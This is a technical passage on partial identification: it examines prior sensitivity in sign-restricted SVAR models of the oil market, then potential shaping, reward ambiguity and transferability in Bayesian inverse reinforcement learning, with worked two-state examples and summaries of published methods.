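*Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (Read and Zhu, 2026) tested the case for narrow sets on a model of the world oil market, using monthly data from 1971 to 2015 on economic activity, oil production and the oil price. The model combines sign restrictions with an upper limit of 0.0258 on the price elasticity of oil supply. It also uses narrative restrictions, which require, among other things, that supply disruptions were the main cause of unexpected changes in production in eight months, including August 1990.

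With so many restrictions, most random rotations violate at least one. The conventional method took 90 hours to produce a million draws, while Read and Zhu's took 3 hours. Their method first lets the sampler violate the restrictions at a penalty, so that it moves towards rotations that satisfy them. It then discards the draws that violate the restrictions and reweights the rest.

The speed matters for measuring the prior's influence. The software estimates the ends of an identified set from the smallest and largest responses among the rotations it has found. If it finds only a few, the estimated set is too short and the prior seems less important than it is. Read and Zhu therefore used about 23,000 draws for each value of φ, enough to meet a published standard of accuracy.

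The ordinary and robust intervals were similar for the effects of an oil supply shock, so the prior on rotations had little influence on those estimates. It had more influence on the estimated responses of oil prices to the two demand shocks, but even there the robust intervals tended to exclude zero whenever the ordinary ones did.

The software found a rotation that satisfied all the restrictions for only about 26% of the posterior draws of φ. An earlier run with 1,000 rotations per draw had put the share at 22%, and the conventional method had put it at less than 1%, so part of the shortfall comes from imperfect searching. The rest may mean that some of the restrictions conflict with the data, in which case the short identified sets would partly reflect a mistaken assumption.

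### How width limits the prior's effect

For an average, the width of the identified set puts a strict limit on what the prior can do. If ℓ(φ) and u(φ) are the ends of the set, any two conditional priors give posterior means that differ by at most

E[u(φ) − ℓ(φ) | y].

If this number is smaller than the smallest difference that would change a decision, there is no need to argue about the conditional prior.

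The choice of prior can change the probability that a parameter lies below a threshold by at most the posterior probability that the threshold falls inside the identified set. In the monetary policy model with narrative restrictions, the identified set for GDP includes zero with a probability of about 97% at one year and 31% at two. The probability of a fall in GDP is therefore almost arbitrary at one year but informative at two, even though the sets have similar widths.

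It also matters why an identified set is narrow, and sometimes the data are the reason. In the example of price and quantity, if the unpredicted parts of the two series have a negative correlation ρ, the identified set for the response of quantity to demand has width √(1 − ρ²). With the same restrictions, the width falls from 1 when ρ is zero to 0.87 when ρ is −0.5 and 0.045 when ρ is −0.999. If price and quantity almost always move in opposite directions, demand shocks can't explain much of their movement.

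In the output gap model, by contrast, the narrowing came from added assumptions. Inoue and Kilian treat sign restrictions as part of the prior and take no position on whether their restrictions are correct. A restriction gives zero probability to everything it excludes, so if it is wrong, the identified set can be short and miss the truth, and the largest possible error will still look small. For a reader who doubts the narrative restrictions, the relevant figure for the largest possible error is the one without them, 0.283 instead of 0.059.

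## The posterior over rewards inferred from demonstrations

When the structural parameter θ is a reward function r, the reduced-form parameter φ is the demonstrator's policy π, which unlimited demonstrations would reveal. The identified set is the equivalence class of all reward functions that predict that policy. By the updating formula, demonstrations can move probability between classes, but rewards within a class keep their relative probabilities from the prior.

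### From a policy back to its rewards

Consider a soft-optimal demonstrator with α = 1 who will keep choosing in the same noisy way. Let V(s) be the logarithm of the sum of exp Q(s, a) over the actions in state s. This is the soft value of the state: the expected discounted reward from s onwards, plus a bonus for keeping choices random. If s′ is the next state, the model consists of two equations:

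Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

Taking the logarithm of the second equation and substituting the first gives

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)].

The analyst learns π from the demonstrations and knows where each action leads, but nobody observes V, which can be any function of the state. For any choice of V, defining r by the last equation gives Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s). Since the action probabilities sum to one, the sum of exp Q(s, a) over actions is exp V(s). V is therefore the soft value of r, and a demonstrator with reward r follows the policy π.

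If two rewards in the same class have soft values V and V + c, the rewards differ by c(s) − γ E[c(s′)]. This is potential shaping, with −c as the potential. For example, suppose γ = 0.9 and the potential is 10 in state A and 0 elsewhere. Shaping adds 9 to the demonstrator's reward on the step into A and subtracts 10 on the next step. Discounted by one step, that loss of 10 cancels the gain of 9, so entering A is neither more nor less attractive than before.

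The identifiability theorem states that two bounded rewards produce the same soft-optimal policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, credits it to Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 for economists' models of repeated choice, and to Cao and colleagues, who stated it in 2021 for inverse reinforcement learning. In the economists' model, people always choose their best option but have random tastes that the analyst can't see. Kang proves that, with suitable random tastes, this model gives the same choice probabilities as a soft-optimal policy.

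Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, restate the result and point out that log π is the member of the class with V = 0. They fix the noise level at 1 because behaviour doesn't separately identify the scale of the reward and the noise in the choices.

Many reward functions are consistent with the same policy. A grid with 100 states and 5 actions has 500 reward values, one for each state-action pair, but the policy supplies only 400 independent numbers, so 100 dimensions of the reward function stay unidentified. With two actions per state, half of the dimensions are unidentified.

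#### Other models of the demonstrator

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) extends the analysis to rewards that also depend on the next state, and to several models of the demonstrator. The classes are larger when rewards depend on the next state, because behaviour depends only on the expected reward of each action. If an action succeeds half the time, a reward of 2 for success and 0 for failure predicts the same behaviour as a reward of 1 either way.

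Many Bayesian methods calculate Q as if the demonstrator will act optimally from the next step on. This model has the same unidentified directions, because adding c(s) to every Q-value in state s leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. It also raises the best Q-value by c(s), so the reward again changes by c(s) − γ E[c(s′)].

A demonstrator who never makes mistakes reveals less, because the analyst learns which action is best but not by how much. In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim describe the rewards that make a given policy optimal as a region bounded by linear inequalities. This region always includes the constant rewards, under which every policy is optimal.

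### Two states and a 50/50 demonstrator

Suppose there are two states, A and B, and two actions, "stay" and "go", where "go" leads to the other state. The discount rate is 0.9 and α = 1. Unlimited demonstrations show that the demonstrator takes each action half the time in both states. The analyst's prior treats the four rewards as independent, each N(0, 1).

Let d = V(A) − V(B), and let k be the average of the four rewards. The equation for r gives

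- stay in A: k + 0.05d
- go from A: k + 0.95d
- stay in B: k − 0.05d
- go from B: k − 0.95d

The coefficients are (1 − γ)/2 and (1 + γ)/2. Any k and d fit the data perfectly. If d is 1 and k is 0, for example, the reward is 0.95 for leaving A and −0.95 for leaving B. The reward for leaving A is 0.9 higher than for staying, but leaving leads to a state worth 1 less, a loss that discounting reduces to 0.9. The demonstrator is therefore indifferent between leaving and staying.

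Since r is linear in k and d, the conditional prior within the class is proportional to the prior density, which depends on the sum of the squared rewards:

4k² + (1 + γ²)d².

So k is N(0, 1/4) and d is N(0, 1/(1 + γ²)), independently of each other. The standard deviation of d is 0.74, and further demonstrations will not reduce it. The value d = 5 fits the demonstrations as well as d = 0 does, but it lies 6.7 standard deviations from the mean.

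The most probable reward function is zero everywhere because each reward had a prior centred on zero. The demonstrated 50/50 behaviour is equally compatible with a demonstrator who doesn't care about anything and one who cares a great deal about leaving A.

Suppose a second analyst expects A to be a good place and gives both rewards in A a prior mean of 1. The limiting distribution of d is then centred on 1/(1 + γ²) = 0.55, with the same standard deviation as before.

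| | First analyst | Second analyst |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most probable reward for staying in A | 0 | 0.53 |
| Most probable reward for going from A | 0 | 1.02 |
| Most probable reward for staying in B | 0 | 0.47 |
| Most probable reward for going from B | 0 | −0.02 |
| Probability that A has the higher soft value | 50% | 77% |
| Predicted policy | 50/50 | 50/50 |

The second analyst would report with some confidence that A is the better state. The two analysts will predict every future choice in this environment equally well.

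#### A demonstrator who heads for A

Demonstrations can change the distribution of d a great deal without identifying it, just as data that revealed only a + b changed the distribution of a. Suppose the demonstrator stays in A 90% of the time and leaves B 90% of the time. With the first analyst's prior, the posterior for d is N(1.09, 0.55), and the probability that A has the higher soft value rises from 50% to 93%.

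The demonstrator may do that because they value being in A or because the trip itself is rewarding. All the reward functions in the next table predict the 90% behaviour exactly. They differ only in the rule used to pick them from the class.

| Rule | Stay in A | Go from A | Stay in B | Go from B | d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most probable under independent normal priors | 1.15 | −0.06 | −1.15 | 0.06 | 1.09 |
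| Most probable under independent Laplace priors | 1.16 | 0 | −1.16 | 0 | 1.16 |
| Reward depends only on the state, average of zero | 1.22 | 1.22 | −1.22 | −1.22 | 2.44 |
| Logarithm of the policy | −0.11 | −2.30 | −2.30 | −0.11 | 0 |
| Staying always has reward zero | 0 | −21.97 | 0 | 21.97 | −21.97 |

In the last row, B is the valuable state because the demonstrator can collect 21.97 by going from there to A. The demonstrator loses 21.97 if it later leaves A, so it seldom does.

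Economists commonly use a rule like the one in the last row, setting the reward of one action in each state to a known value, usually zero. Van der Laan and colleagues generalise this to fixing the average reward in each state under a reference policy. Kang calls the economists' rule "a *normalization*, not a restriction", since it doesn't limit which behaviour the model can represent. This is correct, but the choice of action affects d. If the table had given going a reward of zero instead, d would be +1.16, so an analyst who reads d as the demonstrator's opinion of A needs a reason to believe that the action set to zero is worth nothing. Sometimes there is one, for instance when the action is to leave the market altogether.

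In the example, assuming that rewards depend only on the state removes every unidentified direction except the constant, because the two actions in each state lead to different states. The assumption is partly testable, since it implies that the demonstrator leaves B exactly as often as they stay in A. If they stayed in A 90% of the time and left B 60% of the time, no state-only reward would fit. But when a state-only reward does fit, the data can't show that it is the right member of the class.

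### Priors in published methods

Choi and Kim describe the usual priors for the original method, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The rewards are independent across states and actions. A uniform prior suits an analyst who knows only the range of the rewards, and a normal or Laplace prior suits one who expects them to be near particular values. (A Laplace distribution has a sharp peak and heavier tails than a normal one.)

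The next table shows what each choice implies about d when the demonstrator is 50/50. To make the priors comparable, each reward has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Prior on each reward | Limiting distribution of d | Standard deviation of d | Probability that d is above 1 or below −1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | Normal | 0.74 | 18% |
| Uniform from −1.73 to 1.73 | Triangular, from −1.82 to 1.82 | 0.74 | 20% |
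| Laplace | Sharper peak at zero | 0.58 | 9% |

The uniform prior gives less weight to extreme values of d, because they require the rewards for going to be near the limits of the assumed range, which leaves little room for k to vary. Doubling that range doubles the standard deviation of d, even with unlimited demonstrations.

#### Reporting the most probable reward

Choi and Kim propose reporting the reward with the highest posterior density, known as the maximum a posteriori or MAP estimate. They show that several earlier algorithms with no explicit prior amount to MAP estimation under a particular prior. Of the five algorithms they cover, four correspond to a uniform prior and the fifth, maximum margin planning, to a normal prior. So non-Bayesian methods also have to select a reward from the class.

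Under a uniform prior and a soft-optimal model, all members of the class within the allowed range tie for the highest posterior density. The one an algorithm returns then depends on details such as where the search starts.

Choi and Kim tested the methods on gridworlds, where an agent moves between squares. They drew the true reward weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 0.1 and gave each method 10 demonstrations of 50 steps. The table shows results for the smallest problem, with 36 weights. The error in the learned weights is their Euclidean distance from the true weights. The value lost is how much worse the learned policy performs under the true reward.

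| Method | Error in the weights | Value lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MAP, uniform prior | 4.45 | 0.13 |
| MAP, normal prior that generated the weights | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| Maximum margin planning | 0.85 | 10.74 |

The two MAP versions used the same likelihood and produced about equally good behaviour, but the uniform version's weights were five times as far from the true weights as the other's. Ignoring the demonstrations and setting every weight to zero would have given an error of about 1.9, much smaller than the uniform version's. Maximum margin planning came close to the true weights but acted badly, which Choi and Kim attribute to the small amount of data. Its small error in the weights is probably due largely to the normal prior, which keeps estimates near zero, where most of the true weights were.

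They argue for the MAP estimate over the posterior mean because the mean averages over rewards that conflict with the demonstrations. In their example of five states in a row, the best policy under the posterior mean is wrong in one state, even though the prior was centred on the true reward. The MAP estimate gives the right policy. This problem with the mean comes from limited or noisy evidence. Once the policy is known exactly, an average of rewards from the class is also in the class, because potential shaping is linear. But the MAP estimate is a single reward, so it hides the spread within the class. For the 50/50 demonstrator, it would report only zero.

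#### Putting the prior on the policy

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, use two kinds of prior, the first of which is on rewards. They had earlier used independent Beta distributions, which keep each reward between 0 and 1, but here they prefer a Dirichlet distribution, which makes the rewards positive with a total of 1. Fixing the total prevents the reward from being rescaled, so the analyst can separate the reward from the noise in the demonstrator's choices.

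In their second approach, the analyst puts a prior on policies and updates it with the demonstrations. The analyst puts a second prior on how close to optimal the demonstrator is. For each policy, the method then spreads probability over the rewards that make the policy nearly optimal, using a measure that the analyst picks.

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf find this more natural than assuming a particular formula for noisy choices. It also makes the unrevisable prior easy to see, because the analyst has to write it down separately, as a measure that determines how each policy's probability is divided among rewards. The demonstrations update only the distribution over policies. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf call the measure arbitrary, and it is, but the answer depends on it however many demonstrations there are. Their theorem bounds the number of posterior samples needed to approximate the resulting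 values, but doesn't guarantee that the method recovers the demonstrator's reward.

#### ValueWalk and terminal states

Bajgar and colleagues illustrated ValueWalk, their 2024 sampling method, on a grid of nine squares. They gave each square's reward an independent normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The task ends in one corner, whose true reward is 10. For most squares, the posterior tended to concentrate around the true reward. For the corner, it covered positive and mildly negative values, since the expert might head there to collect a reward or to escape penalties elsewhere. The corner's reward could be negative only if the other rewards were negative too.

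This is potential shaping in a problem that ends. With a discount rate of 0.9, lowering every ordinary reward by 1 and the final reward by 10 lowers every long-run value by 10, so behaviour doesn't change. Suppose unlimited demonstrations covered the whole grid and rewards depended only on the square. Under Bajgar and colleagues' prior, the final reward would still have a standard deviation of 9.6, barely less than its original 10, while each ordinary reward would have a standard deviation of about 1. A plot of the nine posteriors would make the demonstrations look informative about eight squares and useless for the ninth, although the single unidentified direction involves all nine rewards.

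Because ValueWalk samples Q-values instead of rewards, the exact prior density needs a correction factor for the change of variables. Bajgar and colleagues found that leaving the factor out made little difference. Leaving it out can't affect the conditional prior, because the factor depends only on which action is best in each state, and that is the same throughout a class.

#### The Q-based variational method

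*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster approximation for larger problems. It fits a joint normal distribution to the optimal Q-values and derives a distribution over rewards from it. The method models the correlations between Q-values, partly because the likelihood doesn't change when all the Q-values in a state shift by the same amount. Without the correlations, it could understate the uncertainty about this shared shift, as a mean-field approximation does.

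To check the method, they generated 100 random grids of 64 squares and gave it five demonstrations per grid, each five steps long. Its 90% credible intervals for the rewards contained the true value 90.1% of the time, compared with 88.8% for ValueWalk and 52% for AVRIL, an earlier variational method. AVRIL's intervals are too narrow because it keeps only a single estimate of the Q-values.

The comparison is good evidence that the new method approximates the posterior well, but it doesn't show how much information the demonstrations contained about the rewards. The expert visited at most 25 of the 64 squares, so the intervals for the rest must depend largely on the prior. They still had the right coverage because the true rewards were drawn from that prior. As Gustafson showed, credible sets in that case have the right coverage on average whether or not the model is identified.

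In the two-state example, suppose the true rewards in A come from a distribution with mean 1, but the analyst's prior assumes a mean of 0. If the demonstrator is 50/50, the analyst's 90% interval for d covers the truth 81% of the time. If the true mean is 3, coverage drops to 28%. More demonstrations of the same kind would not reveal the mistake in either case.

In larger problems, listing a prior for every state is impractical, so the prior is a Gaussian process. It gives more weight to rewards that are similar in similar states, and therefore to the members of a class that vary smoothly. For a simulated lunar lander, the prior has a mean of −1 everywhere and an initial standard deviation of 50. For Atari games, it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and similarity is measured by comparing patches of the screen.

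For the lander and a driving simulator, the software also fits the prior's standard deviation and smoothness to the demonstrations. This lets the data influence the spread within a class, but only because the model assumes that rewards vary as much in the unidentified directions as in the identified ones, where the demonstrations are informative. If each reward in the two-state example had standard deviation σ, d would have standard deviation 0.74σ. An analyst could estimate σ from how decisive the demonstrator's choices are, but no choice would test whether that σ is right for d.

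### What posterior consistency means for rewards

A posterior is consistent if it concentrates on the truth as data accumulate. Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023) describe their consistency guarantee in *KD-BIRL* as the first for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. Their method uses training tasks with known rewards to estimate how likely each action is under a candidate reward. It then applies Bayes' rule to demonstrations from a new task with an unknown reward.

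The theorem assumes that the set of possible rewards is closed and bounded, that the prior gives positive probability to rewards whose predictions are arbitrarily close to the true reward's, and that the training tasks cover the possible rewards well. Then, as the training data and the new demonstrations both grow without bound, the posterior probability of rewards that predict nearly the same data as the true reward goes to 1.

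So the posterior concentrates on the true equivalence class, as Mandyam and colleagues say. They also write that consistency means the posterior "centers around the true reward function parameter value", which is true only if the class has one member. Both analysts in the two-state example could meet the theorem's conditions if they cut off their priors at some large reward. Each posterior would then concentrate on the class of rewards that predict 50/50 behaviour, but one analyst would still put the probability that A has the higher soft value at 50% and the other at 77%.

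In experiments on a grid of four squares, their posterior was more concentrated around the true reward than those of the competing methods. They present this as an advantage, which it is if the extra concentration rules out rewards that predict different behaviour. Any narrowing among rewards that predict the same behaviour needs another explanation, since a correct likelihood is the same for all of them.

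One possible explanation is error in the estimated likelihood. The method gives more weight to training tasks whose rewards are close to the candidate reward. Two rewards in the same class may be close to different training tasks, so their estimated likelihoods may differ even though their true likelihoods are equal. With a fixed set of training tasks, this error adds up over the demonstrations from the new task. The posterior could then concentrate on one member of the class as if the demonstrations had identified it. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the training data grow too.

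#### Measures of error that ignore the class

Mandyam and colleagues also compare methods by the expected value difference. They draw a reward from the posterior, find its optimal policy and measure how much value that policy loses under the true reward. They take a lower loss to imply that the posterior is more concentrated at the true parameter. But potential shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal, so every reward in the true class has a loss of zero. In the two-state example, the loss would be zero whether d was 0 or 1,000.

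Results on how fast estimates converge call for similar caution. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies rewards that are weighted sums of known features, in tasks with a fixed number of steps. It proves that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. It measures this error in a norm that scales each direction by the curvature of the loss function. The loss is flat in an unidentified direction, so an error there counts as zero however large it is. The estimator is not Bayesian, but the same measure applied to a posterior would also miss its spread within a class.

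These measures are appropriate if the aim is to imitate the demonstrator. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that using the log policy as the reward gives the correct difference in value between any two policies in the same environment. In the two-state example, always staying in A and always switching, starting from A, are both worth 10k + 0.5d, so the demonstrations establish that the two policies are equally good whatever the values of k and d. The demonstrations don't determine d, which can affect which action is best if the actions' destinations change.

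## When the unrevised part of a reward posterior changes behaviour

In the demonstrator's own environment, the part of the prior that the data never revise is harmless, because all the rewards that the data cannot tell apart lead to the same policy. It can matter once the agent's actions have different effects. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique. A model fitted to past decisions may fail after a change in economic policy, because people adapt their decisions to the new rules. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, cite the critique as a reason to look for the reward itself rather than just imitate the demonstrator.

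### Swapping the effects of two actions

Suppose the two-state demonstrator, who chose "stay" and "go" equally often, moves to an environment where the two actions have swapped effects. "Stay" now leads to the other state, and "go" leaves the demonstrator in the same one. The rewards are unchanged, so in A "stay" still pays k + 0.05d and "go" still pays k + 0.95d. Let V′ be the soft value in the new environment and D = V′(A) − V′(B). The long-run values in A are

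Q′(A, stay) = k + 0.05d + γV′(B)

Q′(A, go) = k + 0.95d + γV′(A).

With γ = 0.9, the log-odds of "stay" over "go" in A are the difference between these, −γ(d + D). In B they are γ(d + D), so the gap between the two actions is equally large in both states. V′(A) and V′(B) therefore differ only by the difference between the average long-run values in the two states. That average is d higher in A, so D = d and

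log-odds of "stay" over "go" in A = −2γd.

| d | Probability of "stay" in A, original environment | Probability of "stay" in A, swapped environment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

With d = 1, "go" gives a high reward in A. In the original environment it also took the demonstrator to B, which cancelled the benefit. Now the demonstrator can collect the reward and remain in A.

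Under the first analyst's zero-mean prior, the 90% range for the probability of "stay" in A runs from about 0.10 to 0.90, even with unlimited demonstrations from the original environment. Averaging over the posterior, the first analyst predicts a 50% probability of "go" in A, while the second, who expected A to be a good place, predicts 68%. This is the first observable prediction on which they differ, since they agreed about every choice in the original environment.

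The demonstrator who headed for A 90% of the time is a starker example. Five rules for picking a single reward all reproduced that behaviour exactly. The next table shows what each reward predicts after the swap. "Heading for A" means choosing whichever action leads to A or stays there.

| Rule for picking the reward | d | Probability of heading for A after the swap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most probable under independent normal priors | 1.09 | 44% |
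| Most probable under independent Laplace priors | 1.16 | 47% |
| Reward depends only on the state | 2.44 | 90% |
| Logarithm of the policy | 0 | 10% |
| Staying always has reward zero | −21.97 | almost 0% |

If the reward depends only on the state, the demonstrator wants to be in A and takes whichever action leads there. If the reward is the logarithm of the policy, the demonstrator likes the actions themselves and keeps choosing them, even though they now lead away from A. Cao and colleagues point out that many methods implicitly adopt the second interpretation because they treat the demonstrator as myopic.

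Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a popular 2017 method, is designed to learn a reward that will transfer. It trains a classifier to tell the demonstrator's steps from the agent's, and splits the classifier's score into a reward and a shaping term. Kang shows that this split recovers the reward under four conditions: the reward depends only on the state, actions have deterministic outcomes, the states are suitably connected, and training reaches its exact optimum. If any of these fails, the shaping ambiguity returns. The first condition is the assumption behind the 90% in the table.

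### What another demonstration is worth

Suppose an agent starts in A in the swapped environment and maximises the discounted reward without noise. If it stays in A by always choosing "go", it earns 10k + 9.5d. If it moves to B and stays there, it earns 10k − 8.5d. Staying in A is therefore better when d is positive, and moving to B is better when d is negative.

The first analyst's expected value for d is zero, so the two plans look equally good. Learning d before choosing would raise this analyst's expected reward by about 5.3. It would add about 1.8 for the second analyst, who would choose A without learning d. But once the original policy is known, more demonstrations from the original environment would not raise either analyst's expected reward, because they would not change the distribution of d.

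The precision of d starts at 1.81. If d is near zero, each choice demonstrated in the swapped environment adds about 0.81, so about seven choices halve the standard deviation of d. Unlimited choices would determine d exactly and leave only the constant k unknown.

The new environment might also differ only slightly from the old one. Suppose each action has the other action's effect with probability ε. The same derivation gives log-odds of −1.8εd for "stay" in A.

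| ε | 90% range for the probability of "stay" in A, first analyst | Choices needed to halve the standard deviation of d |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | exactly 0.50 | no number is enough |
| 0.05 | 0.47 to 0.53 | about 2,700 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 | about 27 |
| 1 | 0.10 to 0.90 | about 7 |

Demonstrations provide little information about d when they come from an environment where d hardly affects behaviour. At ε = 0.05, an analyst would need thousands of choices to learn much about d, but an agent with the wrong d would still act almost correctly. The prior causes trouble when the demonstrations come from an environment at the top of the table and the agent has to act in one at the bottom.

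### Demonstrations from several environments

Cao and colleagues prove that two environments can identify the reward up to a constant if the demonstrator has the same reward in both and the environments differ enough. In the example, raising d by one unit adds 0.05 to the reward for "stay" in A and 0.95 to the reward for "go", without changing the demonstrator's behaviour in the original environment. To leave behaviour unchanged in the swapped environment, a change would have to add 0.95 to "stay" and 0.05 to "go". Only adding the same constant to every reward leaves behaviour unchanged in both environments.

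Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) give a computable test for this in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For each action, the analyst forms the matrix I − γT, where I is the identity matrix and T contains the transition probabilities. The matrices for the first environment go in one column of blocks and those for the second in another. With S states, the demonstrations identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the combined matrix has rank 2S − 1. For the two-state environment and its swapped version, the rank is 3, so the pair passes. Rolland and colleagues tested 100 random pairs with 18 states and 5 actions, and all passed.

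Two demonstrators who discount the future differently can also be enough to identify d, even in the same environment. If a second demonstrator had the same rewards but γ = 0.5, the log-odds of "stay" in A would be −0.4d in the original environment. Identifying d this way would take about 20 times as many choices as in the swapped environment.

The rank test gives only a yes or no answer and assumes the analyst knows each policy exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that the test can be badly misleading with finite data. In its example, two experts in different environments both want to be in state 1. Actions have no effect on the next state in one environment and a tiny effect in the other. The pair of environments passes the test, but a reward with the opposite sign explains both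 experts' behaviour almost perfectly. An agent trained on that reward will avoid state 1 as soon as it can control where it goes.

They replace the test with an angle between two sets of reward changes, those that the demonstrations cannot reveal in each environment. A larger angle gives a better guarantee for a new environment. They checked this in a grid where wind sometimes pushed the demonstrators off course, north in one environment and east in the other. The learned reward transferred better when the wind was stronger, because stronger wind made the environments more different. They also prove that a reward learned in a single environment transfers approximately to very similar ones, as at ε = 0.05 above. The constants in these guarantees tend to be large, so the guarantees are more useful for identifying what matters for transfer than for predicting how many demonstrations a project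 will need.

#### Choosing where to watch

An analyst who can choose the environments can learn much faster. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of ambiguity about the reward of a demonstrator who never makes mistakes. Some rewards differ only in representation, such as by an added constant or a change of units, and no environment can reveal the difference. A well-chosen experiment can remove the remaining ambiguity.

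*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) gives a simple procedure for rewards that depend only on the state. In each state, the person can either remain forever or leave for a reference state with a reward of zero. The analyst adds a known bonus or penalty to each state and observes the person's choices. Someone who remains in a state must have a total reward of at least zero there, so each demonstration halves the range of possible values in every state at once. If the rewards start out between −1 and 1, ten demonstrations determine each reward to within about 0.001.

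They also study an agent that can't choose its tasks and receives a demonstration only after a significant mistake. It keeps a region containing all the rewards still compatible with the evidence, acts on the reward at the region's centre, and shrinks the region after each mistake. The number of mistakes grows roughly with the square of the number of states. If the same task keeps coming back, the agent learns nothing more about the reward, but it doesn't need to, because it can copy the first demonstration.

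Usually the analyst has a fixed list of environments to choose from. The method in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) first takes the environments in turn to get a reliable estimate of the reward, then picks whichever environment should add most to what the previous demonstrations have revealed. The paper compares this method and a version that skips the first phase on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The table shows the worst loss for each across 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations.

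| Where the demonstrations came from | Environments that all differed from each other to a similar degree | Environments that differed unevenly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| Ten environments in turn | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| Ten environments, in turn for the first third, then the most informative | 0.029 | 0.136 |
| Ten environments, the most informative from the start | 0.029 | 0.126 |

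When the environments were all about equally different, using more than one brought nearly all of the gain. Choosing carefully among them helped when many were near-duplicates. In a second test with 100 mazes, the version that skipped the first phase and chose carefully from the start needed 20 demonstrations to match what using the mazes in turn achieved with 100. The two-phase method caught up with that version after about 60. The version without the first phase often picked mazes where no goal could be reached. A demonstrator who wanders at random in such a maze shows that all the reachable squares are equally rewarding.

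Villin and colleagues also bound the two-phase method's loss in environments outside the list. More demonstrations shrink one part of the bound but not the other, which comes from reward directions that no environment on the list reveals.

### Rewards that no environment on offer reveals

Experiments of this kind never determine the constant k, and usually this doesn't matter. But if a new task lets the agent stop for a payoff of zero, k matters a lot, because the agent should continue only if the payoff from continuing is positive. Under the first analyst's prior, 10k has a standard deviation of 5 even after d is known.

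Other unidentified directions come from things that the demonstrator can't influence. Suppose a farmer likes sunny days. The farmer's choices depend on the weather because it affects the crops, but they don't depend on the pleasure of sunshine, because nothing the farmer does will make it sunnier. Rolland and colleagues prove that if part of the state evolves independently of everything else, including the actions, no number of demonstrators can identify the reward up to a constant. This is true even if that part evolves differently in each environment. In the farmer's case, the missing information would affect behaviour only if an agent could control the weather.

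The same gap appears when researchers infer what a language model learned to pursue in training. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares a trained model's answers with those of an earlier version. It assumes that training multiplied the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescaled the probabilities to sum to one. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to one prompt leaves the rescaled probabilities unchanged, so each prompt has its own free constant. That constant cancels when the researchers rank answers to the same prompt, but it would not cancel if they compared rewards across prompts, for instance by flagging every answer below a fixed reward.

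### Exploration that experts never show

Demonstrations also do not determine the rewards of situations that never occur in them. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for a fixed environment and starting point, changing the rewards of situations that never occur does not change behaviour, just as potential shaping does not. This becomes a problem when the agent has to do something the expert had no reason to do.

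*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a fruit-picking robot. A person can feel whether a fruit is ripe, but a robot without touch may have to turn it to look at all sides, which the person never demonstrates. The "imitation gap" is the difference between what the expert and the agent can observe.

Their simplest test has two doors. One hides a treasure worth 10 and the other a tiger worth −100. The expert knows which is which and opens the right door. The agent doesn't know, but it can listen for the tiger at a cost of 1. An agent that merely copies how often the expert opens each door will choose at random, for an average of −45. With perfect hearing, listening once and then opening the right door is worth 9. (These figures leave out discounting.)

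The expert would open the right door immediately whether listening cost 1 or 50. The demonstrations therefore show that listening is not very rewarding in itself, but not how bad it is. Vuorio and colleagues supply the missing number with a prior, in three steps:

1. They infer a posterior over rewards from the demonstrations, allowing for the fact that each expert knew the true situation.
2. They rescale the rewards to lie between −100 and 10. They then set the reward for listening to a share c of the maximum and put a prior on c.
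3. They compute the best policy for an agent that doesn't know where the tiger is and can learn about it by listening.

The agent never observes a reward, so only the mean of the prior on c affects its policy. As the mean rose towards 1, the agent listened more, found the treasure more often and met the tiger less often. At exactly 1, listening was as rewarding as finding the treasure, so the agent listened for ever.

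They found the same pattern in a larger maze that the agent saw as an image. Without the prior, the agent began by choosing a door at random. With a prior mean in the middle of the range, it explored about as much as an agent trained on a hand-written reward. With other prior means, it explored too much or too little.

Vuorio and colleagues say that the problem can't be solved without prior information about the cost of exploring. The prior also determines how large a penalty the agent should accept to find the door that the demonstrations show the expert wants. With perfect hearing, listening once is worthwhile if the penalty is less than 55, the difference between 10 and −45. But the −100 for the tiger comes from a range that the researchers chose and call arbitrary. If the worst reward were −20, the threshold would be 15.

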